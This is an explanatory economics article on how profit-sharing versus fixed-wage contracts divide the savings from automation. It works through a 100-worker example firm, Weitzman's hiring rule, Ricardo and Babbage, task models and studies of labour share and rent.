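# Profit-sharing and fixed wages as ways of dividing the gains from automation

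## Two pay contracts and the saving from a machine

Under profit sharing, employees receive part of their employer's profit on top of a wage. Under the more common fixed wage, employer and employee agree on a sum in advance, and the employer owes it whether the year goes well or badly. Economists have mostly compared the two by their effects on unemployment and work effort, but the choice also matters for automation. When a machine takes over paid work, the firm usually spends less to make the same goods. How much of that saving reaches workers, and which workers, depends partly on the pay contract in force when the machine arrives. The contract can also affect whether the firm buys the machine at all.

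In *Employee Participation in Profit and Ownership*, a review for the European Parliament, Pérotin and Robinson (2002) estimated that at least 17 million employees in the EU's four largest countries, about 19% of private-sector employment there, shared in profits or owned shares in their employer in the late 1990s. French law makes one form of profit sharing compulsory for firms with 50 or more employees.

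### What each contract settles in advance

A *fixed wage* (w) is pay per worker that the firm and its workers agree in advance and that does not vary with the firm's results. In the bargain Weitzman (1986) described in *Macroeconomic Implications of Profit Sharing*, the worker gets money pay that does not depend on the company's health, and the company chooses how many people to employ. Owners receive the residual, which is what remains after wages, materials and other bills. They therefore keep the whole gain in a good year and bear the whole loss in a bad one, at least until they lay people off.

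A profit-sharing contract contains two numbers. The *base wage* (b) is the guaranteed part of pay. The *share rate* (θ, the Greek letter theta) is the fraction of profit that goes to workers. Multiplying profit by the share rate gives the *bonus pool*, which the firm divides among the workers entitled to it. If L people work at the firm, R is its revenue after materials, and everyone draws an equal bonus, then

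pay per worker = b + θ × (R − bL) / L

and the owners keep (1 − θ) × (R − bL). The expression R − bL is profit after base wages but before the bonus. With θ at zero the formula reduces to a plain wage, which is why Weitzman treated the wage system as a special case of profit sharing.

Pérotin and Robinson add to the formula the condition that workers must hold their share as an entitlement, a "residual right" to part of the firm's surplus. The basis for calculating it normally exists before anyone knows the year's results. A Christmas bonus that managers hand out when business is good doesn't qualify, and neither does a "thirteenth month" of salary, which stays the same whatever the profit. Bowie remarked in *Sharing Profits with Employees* (1922) that many writers reserved the term "profit-sharing" for shares arranged in advance, though he thought a rigid use of the rule excluded too many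 related schemes. The strict sense seems right for automation, because under a discretionary bonus the owners can wait until the machine is running and then decide whether to share anything.

Profit sharing also doesn't by itself give workers control of the firm. Weitzman's model leaves hiring to the firm, and Pérotin and Robinson found that neither profit sharing nor share ownership necessarily gives employees a say in governance. Under both contracts, owners or their managers decide how many people to employ and whether to install a machine. They calculate differently, though, because in Weitzman's theory a profit-sharing firm weighs an extra worker against the base wage rather than the worker's full pay.

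### The example firm

Suppose a firm employs 100 workers, sells goods worth 8,000 and spends 1,500 on materials. All sums are in thousands of dollars a year, so pay of 50 means $50,000. Here are its accounts under a fixed wage of 50, and under a base wage of 40 with a share rate of 40%.

| | Fixed wage | Profit sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Materials | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Guaranteed pay | 100 × 50 = 5,000 | 100 × 40 = 4,000 |
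| Profit before any bonus | 1,500 | 2,500 |
| Bonus pool | none | 40% of 2,500 = 1,000 |
| Pay per worker | 50 | 40 + 10 = 50 |
| Owners keep | 1,500 | 1,500 |

At the start, workers receive the same income under both contracts, and so do owners. If the profit-sharing workers started out richer, any later comparison would mix up the form of their pay with its generosity. Real schemes may well add the bonus to an unchanged wage, which would leave workers with more at the start and owners with less.

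Several combinations of base wage and share rate yield the same pay of 50 per worker as a base wage of 40 with a share rate of 40%. A base wage of 45 with a share rate of 25% does, and so does no base wage with a share rate of about 77%. The lower the base wage, the larger the fraction of profit the firm must give workers to keep their pay at 50.

The contracts pay the same until something changes. Suppose the price of materials falls and the firm saves 100. Under the fixed wage, each worker still gets 50 and the owners keep 1,600. Under profit sharing, profit before the bonus rises to 2,600 and the pool to 1,040, so each worker gets 50.4 and the owners keep 1,560. Together, the workers receive 40 of the 100 saved without renegotiating their contract.

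A machine changes the number of workers as well as the costs, so its effects are harder to follow than those of a fall in the price of materials. In the example firm, machines can take over 40 of the 100 jobs. The *machine cost* (m) is the yearly cost of having a machine do one worker's job. The *surplus from automation* is the saving or extra output a machine brings, less its cost. Under the fixed wage, those 40 jobs cost 2,000 a year, so if output stays the same, the surplus is 2,000 − 40m, which is positive whenever m is below 50. The *insiders* are the 60 workers who would keep their jobs and, if the firm shares profit, their place in the bonus pool.

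Machines also force the parties to say what they mean by profit. In *net profit sharing* the firm deducts the cost of machines before it works out the pool, and in *gross profit sharing* it works out the pool before that deduction. For now the distinction is idle, since the example firm has no machines and the profit to be shared is 2,500 on either definition. (Weitzman uses "gross" for something else, profit before the bonus.)

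Workers and owners can also stand to lose *rent*, which in economics means income above what they would need to keep their labor or money where it is. If a worker at the example firm could earn 42 in the next best job, 8 of the 50 is rent. A displaced worker who found that other job the next morning would still be 8 a year worse off. Owners can earn rent too, if the firm returns more than their money would make elsewhere.

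The *labour share* is the fraction of a firm's or a country's income that goes to workers. The example firm pays workers 5,000 of its 6,500 income after materials, so its labour share is about 77% under either contract. National figures are lower. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) cites US Bureau of Labor Statistics data showing that the American labour share fell from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019. A separate quarterly series from the Bureau, for nonfarm business, was 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since it began in 1947. Automation is one possible explanation, but economists have also pointed to changes in market structure, so the whole fall cannot be attributed to automation.

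Pay can rise even when the labour share falls. Much depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily capital can replace labour in production. When it is above 1 and machines get cheaper relative to workers, firms shift towards machines so strongly that spending on machines rises relative to spending on wages. In the model of *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), an expansion of AI lowers the labour share whenever the elasticity between labour and AI exceeds 1. Wages still rise if the elasticity is below a second, higher threshold, but they grow more slowly than output. In the example firm, income per worker is 65 and pay is 50. If income per worker rose by 10% and pay by 5%, every worker would be better off, but the labour share would drop from 77% to about 73%.

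### Arrangements that resemble profit sharing

A *piece rate* pays for each unit a worker produces, whatever the firm earns on it. *Revenue sharing* pays a fraction of sales, before the firm deducts its costs. Babbage recorded in *The Economy of Machinery and Manufactures* (1832) that Cornish mines used both in the early nineteenth century. Miners on "tutwork" sank shafts and earned a price per fathom dug. Miners on "tribute" raised ore and took a fraction of its value, from threepence to fourteen or fifteen shillings in the pound. In Weitzman's best-known example, also a revenue share, car workers at General Motors exchange a wage of $24 an hour for two-thirds of the company's average revenue of $36 per hour of labour, which also comes to $24.

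If a machine lowers costs but leaves sales unchanged, a pay pool based on profit grows, while one based on revenue does not. If the machine doubles a worker's hourly output, a piece-rate worker's pay also doubles, until the employer cuts the rate.

*Employee share ownership* gives workers stock in the company. According to Pérotin and Robinson, profit sharing concerns the current year's surplus, while a share also carries a claim on future surpluses, and its owner may be able to keep it after leaving the job. *Taxes with transfers* operate outside the firm. The government collects part of the gain and pays it to people regardless of who employs them or whether they have a job. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) contrasts profit sharing with one such transfer, a universal basic income, because profit sharing operates through the firm's own profit and so interacts with its decisions about automation.

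### Ricardo and Babbage

The worry that a machine's gains might bypass workers entered economic theory when David Ricardo, the English economist and member of Parliament, changed his mind. He had long held that labour-saving machinery benefited everyone. He reasoned that whoever first used a machine would make large profits until competition pushed prices down to the new, lower cost. Workers would then be able to buy more with the same money wages. Some would have to change trades, but the capital that had employed them would still exist and would be used to employ them in something else.

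In 1821 Ricardo added a chapter to the third edition of *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* and withdrew his earlier claim about workers. He wrote that substituting machinery for labour "is often very injurious to the interests of the class of" labourers. His example is a capitalist with £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and tools and £13,000 pays for labour. Each year the workers produce food and necessaries worth £15,000, which replaces the £13,000 and leaves a profit of £2,000. One year the capitalist has half the workers build a machine, so they produce a machine worth £7,500 and only £7,500 of food and necessaries. He takes his usual £2,000 profit out of the food and necessaries, which leaves £5,500 to employ labour the following year. His profit is no lower and his capital is still £20,000, but the fund that supports his workers has fallen by more than half.

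Ricardo claimed only that machinery can reduce the demand for labour. He admitted that he had assumed a sudden discovery to make the argument clear, and that real inventions come gradually and mostly absorb newly saved capital. He also accepted that cheaper goods would make further saving easier and so revive the demand for labour. He opposed discouraging machinery, because capital would then go abroad and employ nobody at home. Even so, an owner looks at net income, and a machine that raises it can be worth installing even when it shrinks the total output that workers live on.

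It is less certain why Ricardo changed his mind. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, think the likely cause was the fate of the handloom weavers, whose weekly earnings fell from 240 old pence in 1806 to 99 in 1820 as power looms spread. A generation earlier, mechanised spinning had made yarn cheap and created a boom in weaving jobs, which could explain his first opinion. The timing fits only loosely. Britain had about 2,400 power looms in 1813 and 14,150 in 1820, compared with some 240,000 handloom weavers, and piece rates had been falling since about 1800, so power looms can hardly account for the early part of the fall. The wage figures are still persuasive evidence of what Ricardo saw around him in 1819 and 1820.

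Charles Babbage, the mathematician who designed early calculating engines, noticed that factory workers who believed their interests conflicted with their employer's would neglect machinery, sometimes damage it, and not give new improvements a fair trial. He proposed making a considerable part of everyone's wages depend on the profits of the establishment. He made this proposal in a new chapter in the second edition of his book, published in November 1832. The preface lists it beside another new chapter, on machinery reducing the demand for labour.

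In the proposal's example, ten skilled workmen with £40 each join two small manufacturers with £200 each, which gives them £800 to start a workshop making fire-irons and fenders. Each person's labour is worth £2 a week, but each draws only £1 as a fixed wage. From the profit they set aside a reserve and the cost of repairing tools, then split the remainder into thirteen equal parts, one for each of the twelve workers and one for the owners of the capital. In ordinary weeks, each worker's share of the profit brings their pay up to £2. In the terms used above, the base wage is half of normal pay, the share rate is twelve-thirteenths, and the scheme leans towards net profit sharing because repairs are deducted first. A worker who found a way to shorten a process would earn a reward, which for an important discovery could be as much as half or two-thirds of the resulting profit for a year or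 so.

Babbage's workshop avoids the hardest part of the automation problem because the people who gain from a new method supply half the capital. He also suggested that meetings of the whole establishment might decide whether to dismiss bad or incompetent workers. In the example firm, by contrast, the owners choose the machine, and the 40 people it replaces have no vote. Babbage expected large capitalists to resist his system, but hoped that competition from successful small workshops would eventually force them to adopt it.

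### Who can receive the saving

Accountants have tried to trace where productivity gains go. IÉSEG's *Who profits from productivity gains?*, an article from a French business school, describes a method called surplus accounting, which splits changes in a firm's profit into changes in quantities and changes in prices and pay. Jean-Philippe Boussemart, Hervé Leleu and Edward Mensah applied it to 63 American industries from 1987 to 2012. In car making, customers took 94% of the gains and employees 4%. Across the economy, a second analysis put 49% with employees, 39% with profits and 12% with suppliers. The spread between those results is a warning against any general rule about who wins. The figures cover productivity gains of every kind, not just those from machines replacing people, and they treat employees as one group. For automation that group has to come apart, which leaves five possible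 recipients:

- **Owners**, who receive whatever part of the surplus no one else has a claim on.
- **Remaining workers**, the insiders, through a bonus pool or through a rise in wages.
- **Displaced workers**, who lose their pay and gain only if something such as severance, a continuing share or a better job elsewhere makes up for it.
- **Customers**, if competition forces the firm to pass lower costs on in its prices.
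- **Makers of the machine**, who are paid through m. A machine that costs its maker 20 a year to supply but rents for 45 leaves the example firm a surplus of only 5 per job under the fixed wage, while the maker earns 25.

The state taxes most of these gains. One person can also have more than one role, as when an insider buys the firm's products or a displaced worker's pension fund holds its shares.

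## Where the saving goes when pay is a fixed wage

Under a fixed wage, a firm gains by automating a job whenever the machine cost (m) is below the wage (w). Suppose the example firm replaces 40 workers with machines rented at 30 each. Payroll falls from 5,000 to 3,000 and the machines cost 1,200. Sales and materials don't change, so profit rises from 1,500 to 2,300. The owners take the whole 800. The 60 insiders still earn 50 each. The 40 displaced workers together lose 2,000 a year in wages until they find other work, and the businesses where they spent those wages lose sales too.

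The owners are first in line for the 800, but they may not keep it.

### Lower prices and higher wages

If rival firms can rent the same machines, one of them can undercut the example firm and still earn more than before. The example firm then has to cut its own price or lose customers. If it sells the same quantity, a 10% price cut lowers revenue to 7,200 and returns profit to 1,500, so customers get the whole saving. Ricardo relied on this process when he first argued that machinery helped everyone. The process seems to have gone almost as far in American car making, where customers took 94% of productivity gains.

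The saving can also fail to reach customers. *Beliefs about Bots* (Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar, 2025) describes German tax advice, where little of it does. A government schedule fixes the fees for many standard services, professional rules restrict advertising and entry, and the law reserves many filings for licensed advisers. A tax advisory firm that automates its bookkeeping can serve more clients, but each client mostly pays the same fee as before.

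Lower prices bring some jobs back because customers buy more. But with its new, lower number of workers per unit of output, the example firm would have to sell two-thirds more to employ 100 people again, and a 10% price cut is unlikely to raise sales that much.

The saving can reach workers through hiring. Before the machines, the firm had 65 per worker left after paying for materials. Now it has 5,300 left after paying for materials and machines, or 88 for each of its 60 workers, each of whom costs 50 in wages. Any firm in the trade that could sell more at the current price would want more staff, and if workers were scarce, employers would bid up their pay. Pay could rise to 63.3 before the firm's profit fell back to 1,500. But the 40 people laid off are looking for the same jobs, so employers have little reason to offer more than 50 until those people have found work.

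| | Before machines | Owners keep the saving | Customers get it | Insiders get it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 8,000 | 8,000 | 7,200 | 8,000 |
| Materials | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Payroll | 5,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,800 |
| Machines | none | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Profit | 1,500 | 2,300 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Pay per worker | 50 | 50 | 50 | 63.3 |
| Labour share after materials | 77% | 46% | 53% | 58% |

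Real cases will fall between these extremes. Even when the insiders get the whole saving and their pay rises by 27%, the labour share drops by 18 percentage points because 40 people have left the payroll.

### The task model

One firm's accounts leave out what happens to pay elsewhere. Economists usually study these wider effects on pay with a *task model*, in which production consists of many tasks and firms assign each one to whichever worker or machine does it most cheaply. Automation means that machines become able to do tasks that only people could do before. *Automation and Rent Dissipation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2025) sets out a version in which some jobs pay rent.

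Automation pushes pay in two directions in this model. The *displacement effect* lowers it, because machines take some of a group's tasks and its members have to compete for those that remain. The *productivity effect* raises it, because cheaper production expands output and firms then need more of every task, including the ones people still do. Acemoglu and Restrepo add a third effect, the loss of rent. If groups of workers don't compete for each other's tasks, the three combine as

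change in average pay = (growth in output − tasks lost) / λ − extra rent × tasks lost

"Tasks lost" is the fraction of the group's employment that machines replace. λ (lambda) measures how easily one task can substitute for another, and "extra rent" is how far rents in the lost jobs exceeded the group's average. Acemoglu and Restrepo set λ at 0.5 and the extra rent at 0.35. If machines take over 10% of a group's tasks and output grows by 3%, the first part of the formula is 2 × (3 − 10), or −14%. The lost rent subtracts another 3.5%, so the group's average pay falls by 17.5%. A group that lost no tasks would gain 6%. In practice, displaced workers move into other people's tasks, which shifts part of the loss onto groups that lost no tasks to machines.

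The balance between displacement and productivity depends on how much the machine saves. At a machine cost of 45, the example firm saves 200 by replacing 40 workers. At a cost of 10, it saves 1,600. The same 40 people lose their jobs either way, but the cheaper machine leaves eight times as much to lower prices and expand output. Economists use the term "so-so" automation for machines that displace many people but save little.

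The speed of automation also affects wages. In the model in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), wages keep rising as long as capital accumulation and the productivity effect outweigh displacement. The same machines could therefore raise pay if they arrived gradually, but lower it if they arrived faster than firms could build up capital.

### How pay can rise while the labour share falls

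The elasticity of substitution decides how a growing stock of machines affects pay, and a small calculation shows how. Let K be capital and L labour, and suppose that one unit of each produces 4 units of output, which workers and the owners of capital split equally. Now quadruple the capital and leave the number of workers alone. In a competitive market the wage equals what one more worker adds to output, which gives these results:

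| Elasticity of substitution | Production function | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8KL / (K + L) | 4 → 6.4 | 2 → 5.1 | 50% → 80% |
| 2 | (√K + √L)² | 4 → 9 | 2 → 3 | 50% → 33% |
| Infinite | 2K + 2L | 4 → 10 | 2 → 2 | 50% → 20% |

When the elasticity is 0.5, machines replace labour so poorly that adding more of them makes workers scarce, and the wage rises faster than output. When it is 2, the wage rises by half but output more than doubles, so the labour share falls to a third. When machines replace people perfectly, one more worker adds 2 units however many machines there are, so the wage doesn't change.

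The calculation treats all capital as alike. Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, distinguishes tools that help workers from machines that operate without them. If the machines improve faster than the tools, firms shift capital from tools to machines, and pay can fall even where substitution is imperfect.

Recent American figures resemble the case with an elasticity of 2. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that output per hour in nonfarm business rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while hourly pay after inflation rose 1.0%. The labour share was 53.0% on preliminary figures, which is a new low because the Bureau has revised up its earlier second-quarter figure of 52.8%. FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), the St. Louis Federal Reserve's copy of the series, shows that the share fell 1.6% over the year,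 the fifth consecutive quarter with a year-on-year fall. The share was 63.9% in early 2000, according to Popular Information's *A new low for American workers* (2026).

None of this shows that automation is the cause. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) cites Rognlie's 2015 finding that much of the measured rise in capital's share came from housing and markups (the margin of price over cost), not from productive capital. The Bureau's series leaves out owner-occupied housing, so markups are probably the more serious concern for that series.

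### The wage-maximizing labour share

David Autor, an economist at MIT, and B.N. Kausik, an independent researcher, argue in *Resolving the automation paradox* that the fall in the labour share has itself raised American wages. The average wage is the labour share multiplied by output per hour, so a technology that cuts the share from 65% to 60% still raises the wage if it lifts output per hour by more than about 8%. At the *wage-maximizing labour share*, a further cut would lower wages by more than the extra output raised them. Autor and Kausik prove that in a competitive economy with constant returns to scale, where doubling all inputs doubles output, this share depends only on the amount of capital per hour of labour.

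They then estimated it for the United States, Japan and ten European countries, and concluded that the labour share in all twelve was above the level that would maximise wages. For the United States, they estimated that a 1% fall in the labour share raises the average wage by 2.4%, and that the falling share accounted for about 16% of real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. Most of the rest came from higher productivity and more capital. They estimated that a slight rise in the labour share from 1995 reduced wage growth in the other eleven countries by about 6%.

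Constant returns to scale seem a fair assumption. As Trammell argues, natural resources account for only a small share of income today, so a larger economy wouldn't run into scarcity very quickly. And similar countries that open their borders to each other don't become much more productive, so the gains from size alone look small too.

Autor and Kausik accept that if market power is pushing the labour share down, wages fall directly and nothing offsets the loss. They estimate the elasticity of substitution at 0.92 for the United States and 0.72 for the other countries. When the elasticity is below 1, more capital raises the labour share, so capital accumulation alone can't explain the American decline. New technology or weaker competition could explain it, but their calculation doesn't separate the two.

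The estimates have another weakness, which has nothing to do with competition. When the elasticity is exactly 1, close to the American figure, their wage formula reduces to

wage = s × A × k^(1 − s)

where s is the labour share, k is capital per hour, and A is total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantities of capital and labour don't explain. A 1% fall in s then changes the wage by about (s × ln k − 1)%, where ln is the natural logarithm. Take a labour share of 0.6 and capital of $200 per hour. The logarithm of 200 is 5.3, so the wage rises by 2.2%. Now count the same capital in thousands of dollars. Then k is 0.2, its logarithm is −1.6, and the wage falls by 2%.

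Both calculations describe the same economy, but the formula holds A fixed while the labour share changes, and what a fixed A means depends on the unit used to measure capital. The theorem still holds for any given set of technologies. But the 16% and the result for the twelve countries depend on counting capital in single dollars and euros, so they are weak evidence that a lower labour share raises pay. The more modest claim that pay can rise while the labour share falls doesn't depend on these results.

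### Machines go first to jobs that pay rent

Part of the 800 may be a transfer from the displaced workers rather than a gain to society. If the next best job pays 42, the 40 displaced workers together lose 320 a year in rent, even if they all find such jobs at once, so the real gain is 480. At a machine cost of 45, the firm would save 200 and the workers would still lose 320, leaving the firm and the workers together worse off by 120. The firm would install the machines anyway, because it compares their cost with the wage it pays, not with what the workers could produce elsewhere.

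Firms' choice of which jobs to automate makes this worse. Suppose two jobs need the same skill and a machine can do either for 45, but one job pays 50 and the other 42. The firm automates only the first. Acemoglu and Restrepo show that if new machines are equally able to do high-rent and low-rent work, firms will automate the high-rent jobs disproportionately, a result they call *rent dissipation*. Losing these overpaid jobs makes the economy run worse, because an employer that has to pay a high wage stops hiring while one more worker would still add a lot to output. Automating the jobs therefore moves people from where they produced most to work where they produce less.

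Acemoglu and Restrepo divided American workers into 500 groups by education, age, sex, race and place of birth, and estimated the share of each group's work that machines took over between 1980 and 2016. In groups that lost 10 percentage points more of their tasks, average pay fell roughly 20% relative to others. About a fifth of that decline came from lost rent, the pay workers had received above what they could earn elsewhere.

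To isolate the rent, they compared workers within each group, assuming that the lowest-paid earn none. For every 10 percentage points of its tasks that a group lost, pay fell by about 16% in the lower part of its pay range but by 25–30% between the 70th and 90th percentiles. At the very top it fell no more than at the bottom, perhaps because machines couldn't do some of the best-paid jobs. They also found that the exposed groups had moved out of jobs with other signs of rent, such as low quit rates and large pay cuts after layoffs. On average, the lost jobs had paid about 35% more than the workers' opportunity cost.

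Some of those jobs may have paid well because they were unpleasant, in which case automating them would be no loss. When Acemoglu and Restrepo used a 1977 survey to adjust for working conditions, one of their estimates of the rent fell from 37% to 28%, so most of the effect remained.

They estimate that cost savings from automation raised American productivity by 3% over the 36 years, but that the loss of high-rent jobs cancelled 60–90% of the gain. The example firm shows how this can happen. If its workers earned 35% more than they could elsewhere, their next jobs would pay about 37, and together they would lose roughly 520 of the 800 that the firm saves.

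The 60–90% range is less certain than the direction of the effect, because it comes from a model that assumes rents stay fixed when machines arrive. If workers took a pay cut to keep their jobs, the firm would have less reason to automate. Acemoglu and Restrepo reply that partial adjustment would reduce the inefficiency but not eliminate it, and that the observed movement out of high-rent jobs suggests pay didn't adjust fully. They make an exception for cases where workers and the firm bargain efficiently over the number of jobs as well as the wage, which keeps employment at its efficient level.

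### What firms share without a formal scheme

An employer who pays a fixed wage can still raise it after a good year. The best evidence on how often this happens comes from patents. *Who Profits from Patents?* (Kline, Petkova and colleagues, 2019) linked American patent applications to tax records and compared firms whose first application the patent office initially allowed with similar firms whose first application it initially rejected. Both groups had followed the same trends before the decision, so later differences in pay probably came from the patent.

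Kline and colleagues found that a valuable patent raised a firm's surplus (pay plus profit before interest, tax and depreciation) by about $12,400 per worker a year, and earnings by about $3,700. Workers therefore received around 30 cents of each extra dollar. Those who had been at the firm since the year of the patent application got 61 cents, or 48 cents excluding inventors. Pay for new hires didn't change. Most of the gains went to men and to people in the top half of the firm's pay range. The researchers conclude that firms share the gains to keep workers who are expensive to replace, and estimate that replacing one costs about as much as a new hire earns in a year.

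If the same 30% applied to the example firm, the insiders would receive 240 of the 800, which would raise their pay from 50 to 54. That share is probably too high when the saving comes from a machine. The firms that won patents went on to hire more people, whereas the example firm has just laid off 40, and a machine that could also do an insider's job would make that insider cheaper to replace.

Brüll and colleagues surveyed employers at 1,736 German tax firms about automation between November 2024 and April 2025. They showed a randomly selected group expert estimates of how much tax work computers could already do, which reached 100% for a tax clerk's core tasks. Employers who saw the estimates for all four occupations in the survey raised their own estimates by 9 to 13 percentage points. This change raised their expected revenue growth by 1.6 points and their expected profit growth by 2.6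 points, but their expected wage growth by only 0.3 points. Their hiring and firing plans didn't measurably change.

Brüll and colleagues read this as a plan to keep the gains. The percentages exaggerate the contrast somewhat, because a firm's payroll is often much larger than its profit. In the example firm before automation, 0.3% of payroll is 15 and 2.6% of profit is 39, so workers would get about 28% of the total, close to the patent result. Tax firms have a different ratio of payroll to profit, and the percentages are employers' expectations, not actual changes in pay and profit. Even so, employers planned very little extra pay when there were more than 3.5 vacancies for every unemployed tax clerk. Brüll and colleagues also cite a study of German architects and engineers in which a 10% rise in regulated fees increased the employers' own income by 8% but did not increase their employees'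 wages.

Danish pay records show a similar pattern. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, found that AI chatbots saved workers about 3% of their time on average and had no significant effect on earnings in any occupation. They ruled out effects larger than 1%, so at most about a third of the gain can have reached pay. Brüll and colleagues report Humlum and Vestergaard's estimate of that share as only 3–7%. These were early chatbots that saved little time, so even a worker who received the full value of the saving would have earned only about 3% more.

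## How a profit share changes the choice between a worker and a machine

When a fixed-wage firm replaces a worker with a machine, it saves everything it paid that worker. A profit-sharing firm saves only the base wage. Its bonus pool is the same fraction of profit however many workers share it, so the displaced worker's bonus goes to the remaining workers, and the owners gain less from the replacement. The size of this difference follows from a hiring rule that Martin Weitzman, an economist at MIT, worked out in the 1980s.

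### Hiring up to the base wage

Weitzman was looking for a way to reduce unemployment without raising inflation, and his argument starts from what the owners keep, which is (1 − θ) × (R − bL). Suppose the firm hires one more worker, who raises revenue after materials by r. The firm pays one more base wage, so the owners' income changes by

(1 − θ) × (r − b)

Since θ is less than 1, the change is a gain whenever r is above b. A higher share rate makes the gain smaller but can't turn it into a loss. The firm therefore keeps hiring until another worker would bring in only b, whatever the share rate. Under a fixed wage it stops sooner, when another worker would bring in only w.

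Suppose a 101st worker at the example firm would bring in 44. Under the fixed wage of 50, the owners would lose 6 by hiring that person. Under the share contract, profit before the bonus rises by 4, and the owners keep 60% of it, or 2.4. The new worker earns 49.9, the same as everyone else at the firm. The firm's total pay rises by 41.6, and the other 8.3 of the new worker's pay comes from the 100 existing workers, who each lose about $83 a year because one more person shares the pool.

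Weitzman compared the switch from wages to profit sharing with a cut in the cost of labour combined with a tax on profit. The cheaper labour changes which level of employment earns the owners the most, while the tax only takes some of their money. If workers take 80% of their pay as a base wage and 20% as a bonus, as in the example firm with its 40 guaranteed and 10 in bonus, the effect on employment is the same as if wages had fallen by 20%, provided total spending in the economy holds up. In *Profit Sharing as Macroeconomic Policy*, Weitzman concluded that the share rate affects how income is distributed but not output, employment or prices.

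His General Motors example shows the same effect without a base wage. Workers swap a wage of $24 an hour for two-thirds of the company's average revenue per hour of labour, which is $36. Under the wage, the company hires until one more hour of labour brings in only $24. Under the revenue share, that hour still brings in $24 but raises labour costs by only two-thirds of that, or $16. The company keeps the other $8, so it wants to hire more.

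The workers' hourly pay falls as the company adds hours, because each new hour brings in less than the average. If hours rose by 10% and every extra hour still brought in $24, average revenue would drop to $34.91 and pay to $23.27. In practice the extra hours would bring in less than $24, because the company would have to cut its prices to sell more cars.

Weitzman called the example extreme, and it shares revenue instead of profit. Russell Cooper, commenting on Weitzman's 1986 paper, pointed out that the share rate θ does affect the firm's decisions under revenue sharing. The owners then keep (1 − θ)R − bL, so they stop hiring when r falls to b / (1 − θ). To pay the same bonus of 10 on top of a base wage of 40, the example firm would have to share 15.4% of its revenue after materials. It would then stop hiring at 47.3 instead of 40, losing most of the extra incentive to hire. Weitzman's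 result that θ doesn't matter depends on the firm deducting base wages before it calculates the pool.

### The machine competes with the base wage

Weitzman wrote about hiring, not about replacing people with machines, so what follows is an extension of his rule and not one of his own results. Suppose the firm rents M machines at m each and shares profit after deducting their cost (net profit sharing). The owners keep

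(1 − θ) × (R − bL − mM)

If one machine replaces one worker and does the same work, R stays the same, L falls by one and M rises by one. The owners' income changes by (1 − θ) × (b − m). The share rate again affects the size of this change but not its sign, so the owners install the machine only if it costs less than the base wage. At the example firm, a machine has to cost less than 40 to replace a worker who earns 50.

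The two contracts therefore lead to different decisions about any machine that costs between 40 and 50. This is what happens if the firm replaces 40 workers at a machine cost of 45 or 30, starting from a position where the owners keep 1,500 and workers receive 5,000:

| | Fixed wage, m = 45 | Profit sharing, m = 45 | Fixed wage, m = 30 | Profit sharing, m = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue after materials | 6,500 | 6,500 | 6,500 | 6,500 |
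| Machines | 1,800 | 1,800 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Guaranteed pay, 60 workers | 3,000 | 2,400 | 3,000 | 2,400 |
| Profit before any bonus | 1,700 | 2,300 | 2,300 | 2,900 |
| Bonus pool | none | 920 | none | 1,160 |
| Owners keep | 1,700 | 1,380 | 2,300 | 1,740 |
| Total worker pay | 3,000 | 3,320 | 3,000 | 3,560 |
| Pay per insider | 50 | 55.3 | 50 | 59.3 |
| Do the owners install? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

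At a machine cost of 45, the fixed-wage owners gain 200 a year by automating, while the profit-sharing owners would lose 120, so they don't automate. At 30, both sets of owners automate, but the profit-sharing owners gain 240 instead of 800 because the other 560 goes to the insiders.

A share rate of 40% gives the insiders 70% of the surplus because they gain in two ways. Profit before the bonus rises by 400, and 40% of that adds 160 to the pool. The insiders also take over the bonuses of the 40 displaced workers, which were worth 10 each, or 400 in all. This second sum was part of the displaced workers' pay, not something the machine produced. The displaced workers still lose their whole 2,000.

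The same transfer gives the insiders a reason to want machines that the owners refuse. At a machine cost of 45, each of the 60 would earn 5.3 more if the firm installed the machines. The other 40 are protected only if the owners make the decision.

Some jobs are easier to automate than others. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, a firm saves the wage minus the machine cost on each task it automates, but each further task is harder to automate than the last. The paper's basic model holds the wage fixed. If the base wage were lower, it would change how many jobs are automated, rather than whether all or none are. Suppose the machine for the easiest job at the example firm costs 21, the next costs 22, and so on up to 60 for the fortieth. Owners gain by replacing 29 workers if they pay a fixed wage of 50, but 19 under the share contract.

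### How much of the pay is really at risk

A firm can offer the same total pay of 50 through contracts that affect automation very differently. With a base wage of 45 and a share rate of 25%, the firm gains by installing any machine that costs less than 45. With no base wage and a share rate of about 77%, no machine is worth its cost if all it does is replace people. Raising the share rate alone would not slow automation, so workers who wanted to use the contract to do that would need to bargain for a lower base wage, along with a higher share rate to keep their pay at 50.

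If the firm adds a profit share without cutting the base wage of 50, the threshold also stays at 50. Suppose the example firm paid out 40% of profit on top of that wage. Workers would start on 56 each and owners on 900. Machines costing 45 would raise the owners' income to 1,020, so the owners would install them. The insiders would receive part of the surplus, but the contract would save no jobs. This is probably the most important practical limit on the argument, because it's much easier to persuade workers to accept a bonus than to give up a fifth of their guaranteed pay for one.

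The word "bonus" can also cover pay that hardly varies. Japanese workers in the early 1980s received about a quarter of their pay as bonuses, but these changed little with profits. Weitzman found, using figures for 1958 to 1983, that when profits were 10% below trend, bonuses were only about 1.4% lower than they would otherwise have been. He estimated very roughly that 3% of Japanese pay behaved like a true profit share and the rest like a base wage. Alan Blinder of Princeton tried other specifications and got shares from zero to 6.3%. Takatoshi Ito doubted that the bonuses were comparable to profit sharing, because firms and unions usually negotiated them and workers expected them. With a 3% profit share, the example firm would treat labour as 3% cheaper than it was, rather than a quarter cheaper, and its automation threshold would fall from 50 to 48.5.

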